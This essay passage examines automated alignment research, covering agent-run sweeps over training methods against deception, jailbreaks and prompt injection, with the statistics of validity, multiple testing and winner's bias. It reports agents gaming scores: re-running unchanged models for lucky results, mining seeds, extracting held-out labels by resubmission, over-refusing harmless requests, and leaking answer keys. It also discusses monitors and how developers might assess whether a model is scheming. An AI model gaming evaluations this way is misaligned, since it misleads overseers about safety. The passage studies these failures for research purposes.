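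The experiment on jailbreaks was larger. Three teams of eight agents each worked against a different benchmark, HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. Together they trained and scored 453 methods. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had never been scored on. For every team, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the unseen scores rose and the other two fell.

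The searches that used several benchmarks did much better. Their methods improved scores on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures and made the models safer in nearly all of the Petri audits, which ran for one, three or five turns of conversation. The gains on the held-out benchmarks also persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The audits are the cleaner evidence because the researchers had used the held-out benchmarks to choose which leading method to audit, but had not used the audits to choose anything.

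Some of these held-out tests closely resembled the ones the agents had used. For power seeking, both the search and the held-out test used games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games, with different games in each. The held-out tests were also designed to detect the same kind of failure as the search. The results show that the methods work in new situations similar to those in the search, but not that a model has become honest or safe in general.

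Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different points on the leaderboard for two failures. They ran 100 Petri audits on each method and scored them from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
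| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The score had some validity, since methods in the middle were much safer than those at the bottom. But the top method was hardly better than a middling one, and on deception it was slightly worse, though within the margin of error. The bottom method for deception left the model significantly worse than no training, even though its score had improved a little on every benchmark.

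A random sample of five methods from such a leaderboard has a 97% chance of including one from the top half, so on these two failures most of the later trials seem to have raised the score but added little safety. The random sample somewhat overstates how little they added, because agents built on earlier methods and a search that stopped after five would have had a weaker set to choose from. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety may instead have levelled off because the small models were already about as safe as half an hour of training could make them, or that it may have kept improving steadily but too slowly to detect in four audited methods. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to decide between these explanations.

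### Why different tests help

Suppose that each of k tests has validity ρ and that each is wrong in its own way, so that their errors are unrelated. In the average of the tests, the true value counts in full while the errors partly cancel. The validity of the average is

ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/k).

Three tests that each have a validity of 0.5 have a combined validity of 0.71. In a sweep of 100 methods, using all three helps as much as running about thirty times as many trials with one of them, and building two more good tests is often much easier.

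The benefit shrinks if the tests share their errors. If the errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, three tests reach a validity of only 0.58, and adding more can't raise it above 0.63, which is still lower than the validity of three tests with unrelated errors.

Scannell and Bosley find the same pattern in drug screening. A second test helps most when it agrees closely with the true outcome and little with the first test. If it mostly repeats the first test and has little connection to the outcome, adding it can lower the share of accepted molecules that succeed. They warn that a test is not valid simply because it agrees with other tests, and that several mediocre tests are not always a good substitute for an excellent one. In one example, a single screening step with a validity of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each real success, compared with 33 for two steps at 0.7 and 70 for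 three steps at 0.6.

Using several different tests also makes success rarer, because few candidates do well on all of them. A search needs many attempts to satisfy a rule as strict as the geometric mean in the August study, and a researcher who could afford only ten trials might have had to settle for a more forgiving score. Cheaper trials can therefore improve validity, if researchers use the savings to apply stricter tests as well as to try more methods.

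But someone has to know which tests fail in different ways. Chen and colleagues required the benchmarks for each failure to differ from one another in subject matter, how their creators produced the data, scoring, or form, such as a single question or a longer conversation. For jailbreaks, they combined harmful requests disguised by a string of odd characters, by role-play, and by rewording, so that a model could not succeed by learning to spot only one disguise. These choices are part of framing the problem, because they determine what counts as resisting a jailbreak before any agent proposes a method.

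Agents in both studies also exploited flaws in the scores. In April, some of the resulting methods passed tests on new kinds of questions because those tests had the same flaws.

The single-benchmark jailbreak searches show that switching benchmarks does not fix an error both benchmarks share. On HarmBench, methods that failed the refusal check had closed 80% of the headroom, compared with 29% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT the figures were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required at least 58%. Both benchmarks reward refusal, so averaging them would not have corrected the error. The researchers also had to measure how the model responds to harmless requests, and they could see the need for this only because they had already decided that a safe model should still be useful.

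## How many trials turn chance into findings

Even a test that measures the right thing will sometimes give a useless method a good score. The test may happen to contain questions that suit the trained model, or training may start from a lucky set of random numbers. A researcher who tries one method can often ignore such accidents, but a sweep of a thousand methods will contain dozens of them, with scores that look the same on a leaderboard as those of methods that work.

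### What share of the findings are real

Researchers usually guard against luck with a threshold, α. They calculate the probability that a method with no effect would produce a result at least as extreme as the one they saw, and count the result as a finding only if that probability is below α. The usual threshold is 0.05, so one ineffective method in twenty passes. A method that works can also fail the test. The probability that it passes is the test's statistical power, which rises with the size of the effect and the amount of data.

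In medical research, Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined these numbers into a formula for the share of positive findings that are true. With p as the hit rate, the formula is

power × p / (power × p + α × (1 − p)).

Suppose a sweep tests 1,000 methods with a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05, and 1% of the methods work. It will find 8 of the 10 that work, but it will also pass about 50 of the 990 that don't, so only 14% of its findings are real. If researchers first rule out weak options until 20% of those left work, another 1,000 tests will produce 160 real findings and 40 false ones, so 80% are real.

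Careful framing raises the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Unlike the saving in trials, this benefit doesn't shrink as trials become easier to run. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* advises researchers to select their hypotheses carefully, because selecting them poorly produces more false positives.

The formula has no term for the number of trials, so at a hit rate of 1%, 14% of findings are real whether a sweep tries 1,000 methods or 10,000. The larger sweep produces ten times as many false findings to sort out. The share of real findings falls when researchers try methods that few people would have expected to work, and trying such methods is much of the point of a sweep.

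Searches for patterns in AI behaviour have had error rates in this range. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that look for general patterns in another model's behaviour, for example that more than a fifth of its summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words. An agent can easily find a few long summaries and mistake them for a pattern. With existing search methods, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

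### The best of many noisy scores

Many sweeps skip the threshold and keep the method with the highest score. This creates winner's bias, because a method is more likely to come first if luck has raised its score. Chen and colleagues warn about this bias in their August study, in which each winning score was the best of roughly 150.

The size of the bias depends on the noise and the number of methods. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, give the standard formula for the expected best of J equally good attempts,

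μ + s × c,

where μ is their true average, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and c is the expected maximum of J standard normal draws. Suppose that 150 methods all have a true score of 70% and that a separate set of 200 questions measures each one. The noise has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points and c is about 2.65, so the winner will score almost 79% on average, though it is no better than the rest. The inflation in the August study was probably smaller than this. All the methods for a given failure faced the same tests, so they shared some of their luck, and the overall score combined several tests.

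The formula also implies that if two methods are equally good on average, the one that varies more from run to run is more likely to produce the top score in a sweep.

Ning and colleagues measured how much of a winning idea's gain remains when the idea is implemented again. They wrote fixed descriptions of ideas for classifying tabular data, such as filtering out some of the input features, and had agents write several independent programs from each description. They used one part of the data to choose an idea and its best program. When agents could freely read and edit files, the chosen program beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on that part and by 0.80 on new data. New programs written from the same description gained only 0.35 on average.

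Some of the first drop may have come from a change in the amount of training data, and a few data sets account for most of the second. On the median data set, the gap between the chosen program and the fresh ones was only 0.02 points. Still, a good score is better evidence that a program works than that the idea behind it does. This matters in alignment because a developer may want to rebuild a method found on a small model for a much larger one.

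A threshold also creates winner's bias, because only an exaggerated effect can pass it when the sample is small. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* compared small samples of brain recordings with a full data set. At a sample size of 30, power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the features that passed had effects more than five times as large as in the full data.

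Some agents in the August study exploited noise deliberately. Of the 1,601 methods, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 as cheating, and 26 of those re-ran an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. One agent reasoned that re-running was rational because it was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It was right about the statistics, since the best of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the model's true level. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. None became a reported winner.

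A monitor can catch an agent that submits the same model five times, but it has no reason to flag fifty slightly different versions of one method, even though they give the search almost as many chances to find a good result by luck. The crowded August searches often worked this way.

The April agents had unlimited submissions, and each one was another chance at a lucky score. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices made in training), kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had essentially become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Data used this way can't then give an unbiased measure of the chosen method.

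### Noise costs surprisingly little to remove

Defenders of brute-force search can reasonably reply that nobody has to use a threshold of 0.05. A similar point came up in the debate over Ioannidis's formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that his model severely understates how much strong evidence can show. Ioannidis (2007) replied, under the same title, that his equations work with any threshold, including much stricter ones.

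The usual correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, 0.05 becomes 0.00005. This sounds ruinous, but it takes only about three times as much data per test. As *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains, the sample size depends on the kind of test, the threshold, the power and the size of the effect. For a simple comparison of averages, it is proportional to

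(z₁ + z₂)² / effect²,

where z₁ is how many standard errors from zero a result must be to pass, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 0.8.

- At a threshold of 0.05, z₁ is 1.96, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.8.
- At a threshold of 0.00005, z₁ is 4.06, and (4.06 + 0.84)² is 24.0.

The second figure is 3.1 times the first. Dividing the threshold by a million multiplies the required sample size by only five. Extreme flukes are so rare under a normal distribution that a slightly stricter test removes nearly all of them.

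With three times the data, the sweep with a 1% hit rate still finds 8 real methods but only 0.05 false ones on average. More than 99% of its findings are now real, compared with 80% for researchers who used framing to raise the hit rate twentyfold and kept the old threshold. Where noise is the only problem, collecting more data is often a better use of resources than careful thought. A longer test is enough if most of the noise comes from the test, but if it comes from training, researchers have to train each model several times, which takes more compute.

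Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tried a correction of this kind in a live search. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest types. One rule accepted a change only if it passed a threshold of 0.05 divided by 1,600, the number of possible comparisons. With 2,000 test examples this rule was far too strict, and the program improved by only 2.35 points. With 10,000 examples the program improved by 6.90 points, close to the 7.19 from accepting the best-scoring change in each round, and none of the changes the rule accepted in 30 runs was false.

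At the smaller test size, the simple rule accepted roughly 390 changes, 75 of which brought no real improvement, yet the program still gained 7.04 points. So a search can still improve a program after accepting many useless or harmful changes, provided that the real improvements outweigh them. This favours brute force if only the final program matters, but a researcher who relied on the rule to learn which changes helped would be wrong about one in five of those it accepted.

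### Bias survives any amount of data

Everything so far assumes that errors are random. Ioannidis treats bias separately, defining u as the share of analyses that would not have produced a finding but are reported as one because of flaws in the design, data, analysis or reporting. In a sweep, such a flaw might be a test that a model can pass without doing what the researchers want. The table applies his formula to 1,000 tests with a power of 0.8 and a hit rate of 1%.

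| Threshold | Bias (u) | Real findings | False findings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 0.00005 | None | 8 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 8 | 144 | 5% |
| 0.00005 | 10% | 8 | 99 | 8% |

The stricter threshold solves the problem when there is no bias, but it hardly helps when the bias is 10%. In his 2007 reply, Ioannidis calculates that as both kinds of random error shrink to zero, the share of findings that are true can't exceed R/(R + u), where R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses and u is the bias. For a hit rate of 1% and a bias of 10%, that limit is 9%, even with infinite data. Raising the hit rate to 20% lifts the limit to 71%, and removing the bias lifts it to 100%.

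In the April study, for example, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a math problem was often correct, so it could judge solutions by counting answers. On coding problems, an agent grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. These tricks did predict the labels. Testing them on a million more problems of the same kind would have measured their accuracy very precisely, but the researchers would still have learned nothing about supervising a strong model with a weak one.

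The formula probably overstates how reliable an automated search's findings are, because it treats the bias u as fixed. Agents optimizing a score can learn which flaws raise it and exploit them again, so bias can grow as the search goes on. They can learn less from noise, since a lucky result doesn't repeat on fresh data.

Researchers can reduce the noise in a sweep without any new idea about the problem, by buying more test questions or training runs, but they can reduce bias only if somebody suspects a particular way the score could be wrong. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents in science. Code that is easy to produce usually leads to progress in software because strong tests check every version. In much of empirical science, only experiments can provide that check, and easy analysis without them can produce many plausible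 positive results. The paper therefore calls for experiments designed to challenge a hypothesis. The August check for refusals of harmless requests was an experiment of this kind.

### Where a sweep beat theory

Genetics provides the best example of a sweep replacing careful thought about which options to try. For years, researchers looking for the genetic causes of depression chose candidate genes by theory. The serotonin transporter gene looked promising, for instance, because common antidepressants act on the protein it encodes. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes, with few robust findings. Many of the tests were also too small. Even a pooled analysis of 39 studies of the serotonin transporter gene had only 66% power, and others had much less.

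Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They preregistered their analyses and tried several definitions of depression. They found no clear evidence for any of the candidates, and the 18 as a group were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes, so the earlier positive results were probably false.

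*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

Researchers used theory to pick candidate genes, which was supposed to raise the hit rate. If the 18 chosen were no better than other genes, theory left the hit rate about the same. The share of positive findings that are true depends on the real hit rate, and researchers who overestimate it will accept weak evidence because the hypothesis already seems likely. Framing can therefore lead researchers to miss the right options and accept the wrong ones too easily.

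A genome-wide association study tests common variants across the whole genome without a theory about which ones matter. Ioannidis used a hypothetical example to show that such a study can produce mostly false findings. In it, ten of 100,000 variants affect the risk of schizophrenia, and the study has a power of 0.6. At a significance threshold of 0.05, it finds six real variants and about 5,000 false ones, so a finding has roughly a 0.1% chance of being true.

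Geneticists dealt with this by adopting a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. In Ioannidis's example, keeping the same power at this threshold takes 6.6 times as many people. The scan would then find the same six real variants, with only 0.005 false ones expected.

A strict threshold was not enough, though. *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*, a 2015 review, reports that genome-wide studies had also failed to identify clear variants for depression. The effects were much smaller than researchers had hoped. Because the sample needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, an effect a tenth of the expected size requires 100 times as many people, a far larger increase than the stricter threshold requires. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), Matthew Keller, senior author on the Border study, says that depression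 is heritable but that a very large number of variants each contribute a tiny amount. Larger scans have since found dozens to hundreds of associated regions, according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*. Genome-wide findings in general have held up well in new samples.

This was possible partly because geneticists could list the common variants in advance, so they knew how many tests to correct for. They had a defined trait, huge samples, and separate groups of people in which they could repeat the result. It also helped that people's genes don't change in response to a study's results, whereas an AI agent designs its next method after seeing the last score.

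Even so, the scans needed protection against bias. If a variant is more common in one ancestry group, and doctors diagnose depression more often in that group for unrelated reasons, the variant will appear to raise the risk of depression. A larger sample will make this false link look more certain. Geneticists had to recognise the problem and compare people of similar ancestry.

Critics also object that a scan often leaves the mechanism unexplained. A variant may reliably accompany depression without anyone knowing which gene it affects, or how. This matters more for designing a drug than for predicting risk. In alignment, a method that reduces deception for unknown reasons could still be useful, but researchers would have little basis for predicting whether it will work on the next model. Theory may also help researchers choose what to test in special cases. *Investigating the role of the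 relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a candidate-gene study with largely negative results, supports the move to genome-wide scans but allows that the candidate-gene approach may suit particular situations.

Alignment sweeps have only some of these advantages. Nobody can list all possible training methods, and a term like "deception" is harder to define than a genetic variant. But extra test questions are much easier to get than extra patients, so noise should be the easier problem to solve.

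### Remedies for a lucky winner

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on data that the search never used. Luck in the first score doesn't carry over, so selection doesn't inflate the second score. Moonesinghe and colleagues show that replication can greatly increase the share of findings that are true. In the sweep with a hit rate of 1%, requiring a method to pass two independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 leaves about 6.4 real findings and 2.5 false ones, so 72% are real. A third test raises the share to 98% but reduces the number of real findings to about five.

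If researchers test a fixed list of methods on a held-out set, they can correct for the length of the list. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this correction fails when earlier results influence what people try next, because the new methods then depend on chance patterns in the same data. The April agents were an extreme case. For each of the five questions they were least sure about, they changed only that answer, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions suppressed such tricks only when it was extremely tight, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

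Another approach limits what each submission reveals. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm lets researchers use their training data freely but controls access to the held-out set. If a result is about the same on both sets, they learn only that it is. If the two differ, they receive the held-out result with random noise added. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the researchers don't overfit too often.

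Dwork and colleagues also show why brief feedback is safer. After receiving k bits of information about the held-out set, a search can have been led to at most 2ᵏ different next methods, so researchers can correct as though they had tested them all. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 possibilities, and correcting for that many takes about three times the data, by the earlier calculation. If agents see 150 three-digit scores, they receive about 1,500 bits, and the same correction would take roughly 270 times the data.

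That is a worst case. Sun and colleagues note that people who reuse benchmarks often overfit less than the theory predicts. In their own experiment, the simple rule overstated a gain of about seven points by only 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and 0.15 with 10,000. They also tested a rule that reports only which change it has accepted, if any, and corrects for every possible history of such decisions. In 60 runs on this task, it accepted no false changes and improved the program about as much as the simple rule did, even though the search received less information.

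Error control can cause searches to miss more real patterns. Madras and colleagues spent half of each agent's budget on finding patterns and the other half on testing them with new outputs. They measured the evidence for each pattern with a bet that starts with $1 and has an expected total of at most $1 if there is no real pattern. A large total is evidence that the pattern is real. With 50 candidates and a target of at most 10% false findings, a finding that passes alone needs $500, but if ten pass together, each needs only $50. This procedure reduced the share of false findings to about the target, but on average the searches found 36% fewer real patterns for the same budget. Another method in the paper recovers some of this loss by correcting for the number of patterns actually tested instead of a maximum set in advance.

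A method can score well because of luck in training, so checking it requires new random seeds as well as new test data. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent that first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure how much the score varies by chance. It then ranks its candidates and re-runs the top few with seeds not used in the ranking. A gain counts only if it exceeds the seed noise by a set margin. Re-running the best five of 150 methods with four new seeds each would take 20 extra runs, or 13% more training.

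Replicating every candidate may be wasteful. Ning and colleagues found that choosing ideas by the average result of five programs per idea was not significantly better than using one program per idea. Their study covered only four kinds of idea on tabular data, but it suggests saving most of the replication for the leading candidates.

Researchers can also be misled by explanations invented after the result. The August study guarded against this by freezing each agent's description before training and publishing it unchanged alongside the score. Approval applied only to the exact code that the monitor had checked, so an agent couldn't secretly change the method either. Freezing descriptions doesn't remove winner's bias, because luck will still account for part of the best score among 150 honestly described methods. But it leaves a record of everything the agents tried, including the failures.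 Readers can use that record to correct for the number of trials, which readers of the candidate-gene literature couldn't do because they never had the count.

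## What happens when the question has no score

Researchers can correct for luck and bias only when they can repeat a measurement, and for many alignment questions they have nothing to measure. A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know if it would deceive its overseers once the stakes were high enough, and no benchmark can measure that.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

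A sweep can work on some fuzzy tasks. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses reliably, so their judgements can serve as a score. Sweeps are harder to use on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistake.

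The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number go up | They see whether a measured quantity improved | Which training method reduces sycophancy most? |
| Normal science | They test interpretations against experiments, and sometimes against mathematics | Does training a model to write insecure code make it misbehave in other ways? |
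| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | What evidence would justify trusting a model more capable than its overseers? |

Anthropic's April and August searches were number-go-up research. The question about insecure code takes more judgement because someone has to decide which other behaviours to examine and which rival explanations to rule out. Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic about automating such work. Empirical science has a good record because researchers keep correcting their interpretations through experiments, and alignment researchers can rerun and inspect their models far faster than biologists can grow cells.

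He is more worried about conceptual research, which includes identifying threats and making overall safety arguments. Philosophy and far-future forecasting have the same difficulty, and people in those fields disagree for a very long time. He classifies research by what checks are available, not by how much thought it takes. Einstein's relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because it made testable predictions. Questions can also become testable. Researchers could once only argue about deceptive alignment, but now they can run experiments on parts of it.

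### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that experiments could help answer but no single number could settle. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as conference reviewers would. The agents could not have memorised the answers or looked them up, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

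One of the papers was about alignment, specifically whether a language model's persona can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). This matters for safety because personas affect how readily a model exploits flaws in its goals. The other paper was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for when such a model became less accurate on new data, and the alarm had to work without the correct answers.

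Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and further credit for renting processors. It could use the web, delegate work to other copies of the model, and check at any point how much time and money it had left.

The agents managed the engineering. They surveyed the literature, debugged rented processors that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers and gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing, although they found a few minor results interesting.

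Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong later, when deciding what their experiments had shown. The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but after five hours it settled on the first because it had some basic positive results, and ignored the other two. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. With over 100 hours left, it concluded that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist, and wrote a paper saying so. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

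The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so rejecting ideas too quickly left them with the weakest. More trials could have helped. If a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops an idea after one negative result will lose 70% of the ideas that work. Running five independent experiments before giving up would reduce that loss to 17%, but would also produce more false alarms to check. Both agents could have afforded this, since each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. But they would first have had to recognise that failure on a few hand-picked examples was weak evidence.

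A score would have made that easier to see. In the August searches, an agent that had closed 20% of the headroom could see on the leaderboard that another had closed 30%. The closest thing the shadow agents had to a score was a copy of the model, which reviewed their drafts. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. They reran individual experiments but never abandoned a failing project to start again. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the persona paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

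Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol. This agent, by contrast, spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and began testing a promising one at scale only when most of the budget was gone. It also failed to make a novel contribution. On the brute-force view, plentiful trials should make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. In these runs, the agents ran plenty of trials and had good early ideas, but they judged poorly when to drop an idea, test it harder or start over.

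### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues chose them to represent ambitious empirical work. Agents might do better on routine questions, which make up an unknown share of the research that matters.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than a stranger. The core research team is also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, a bias the paper discloses. The overlap between the human and AI reviews suggests that the flaws were real. But the overlap can't show that the AI reviewer was a good judge, since that reviewer might have rejected every paper it saw.

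Some of the failures may have come from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory. Kirgis and colleagues used a scaffold called OpenClaw, and a bug in it forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the persona run. The agent lost some of its context each time. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol used a different scaffold and showed most of the same failures, which makes this explanation less likely. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. That may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

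Newer models may do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, notes that tests like this one used older models than most of the recent successes it covers. In Kirgis and colleagues' own pilot runs, agents that did not reason before acting wrote worse papers, so the missing judgement may improve with the model. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later benchmark with problems from 15 papers, includes Fable 5 and other newer models. In early experiments for that benchmark, agents often ended their sessions without a complete submission, so the two shadow runs were not alone in stopping too soon.

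### Nine hundred agents with a topic but no target

*A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, gave agents more freedom to choose their questions. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, most of them experiments on small language models.

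The largest group of studies was about continual learning, in which a model is meant to keep learning new things without forgetting old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of these studies with 166 human-written papers on the subject from major conferences.

| Share of papers that | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
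| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built, and proposed no solution. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

The true gap is probably smaller than 70 points, because conference reviewers had already selected the human papers, partly for novelty. Plenty of rejected papers also propose new methods, but if none did and conferences accepted one submission in four, the human figure for all submissions would be about 22%, almost the same as the agents'. In a blinded comparison with ordinary human preprints, two Gemini models scored the agents only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale.

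The agents did well at checking their work. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Agents also audited headline findings by recomputing them, and reproduced every claim they tested. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were not publishing only positive results. The Gemini judges scored the agents about two points higher than the human authors for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in proportion to the evidence.

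Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) described the agents' research as more rigorous than human work but much less novel. The claim about rigour needs qualifying because, according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage in the blinded ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The procedure may therefore explain much of the advantage, and people can design such a procedure without knowing what the agents will discover.

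The agents were much weaker at interpreting their measurements. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The TabPFN agent made a similar mistake. Suppose half of all tested ideas work, and each test has a power of 0.2 at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Out of 1,000 ideas, 400 good ones and 475 bad ones will fail the test, so 46% of the apparent failures are ideas that work. A search that records them all as failures will steer later agents away from good ideas. The agents also sometimes misread their equipment, and once plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on model calls as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

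### Whether an AI judge can supply the missing score

If a model could judge research reliably, agents could search for good papers as they now search for good training methods. The 936-agent study tested something like this with a journal run by the agents, whose referees read only the text of each paper. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. An author who wanted to please such a referee would do better to leave the limitation out.

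The journal's editor did better by reading the submitted code. In 15 minutes it found serious problems in three submissions, one of which got its results by looking up the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own paper and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer significant, and the agent withdrew the paper. A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. The paper's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

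A search can use an AI judge to check whether the code does what the paper claims, because the judge can run it. Judging whether a finding matters is harder. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had developed from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges, including the best available models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. But a fairly small model trained on the ratings beat those models by up to 27%, and was about as consistent with the scientists as human peer reviewers are.

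So researchers can build a score for this kind of judgement if they collect enough human opinions, but it will also reproduce the habits behind those opinions. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than about whether it was new. A sweep that maximised their approval would therefore tend to select familiar ideas.

### How more evidence can add confidence without accuracy

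Bowkis and colleagues see the greatest danger in automated research appearing to succeed. They consider a developer that uses one generation of AI agents to study whether the next is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even assuming that the agents doing the research are not scheming.

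A developer can't test a powerful model by deploying it where it could do serious harm, so it has to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much a result on the stand-in reveals about the real model, which is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Scientists have made similar judgements badly before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only by deploying a dangerous model.

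Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in automated research to be harder to spot, partly because developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

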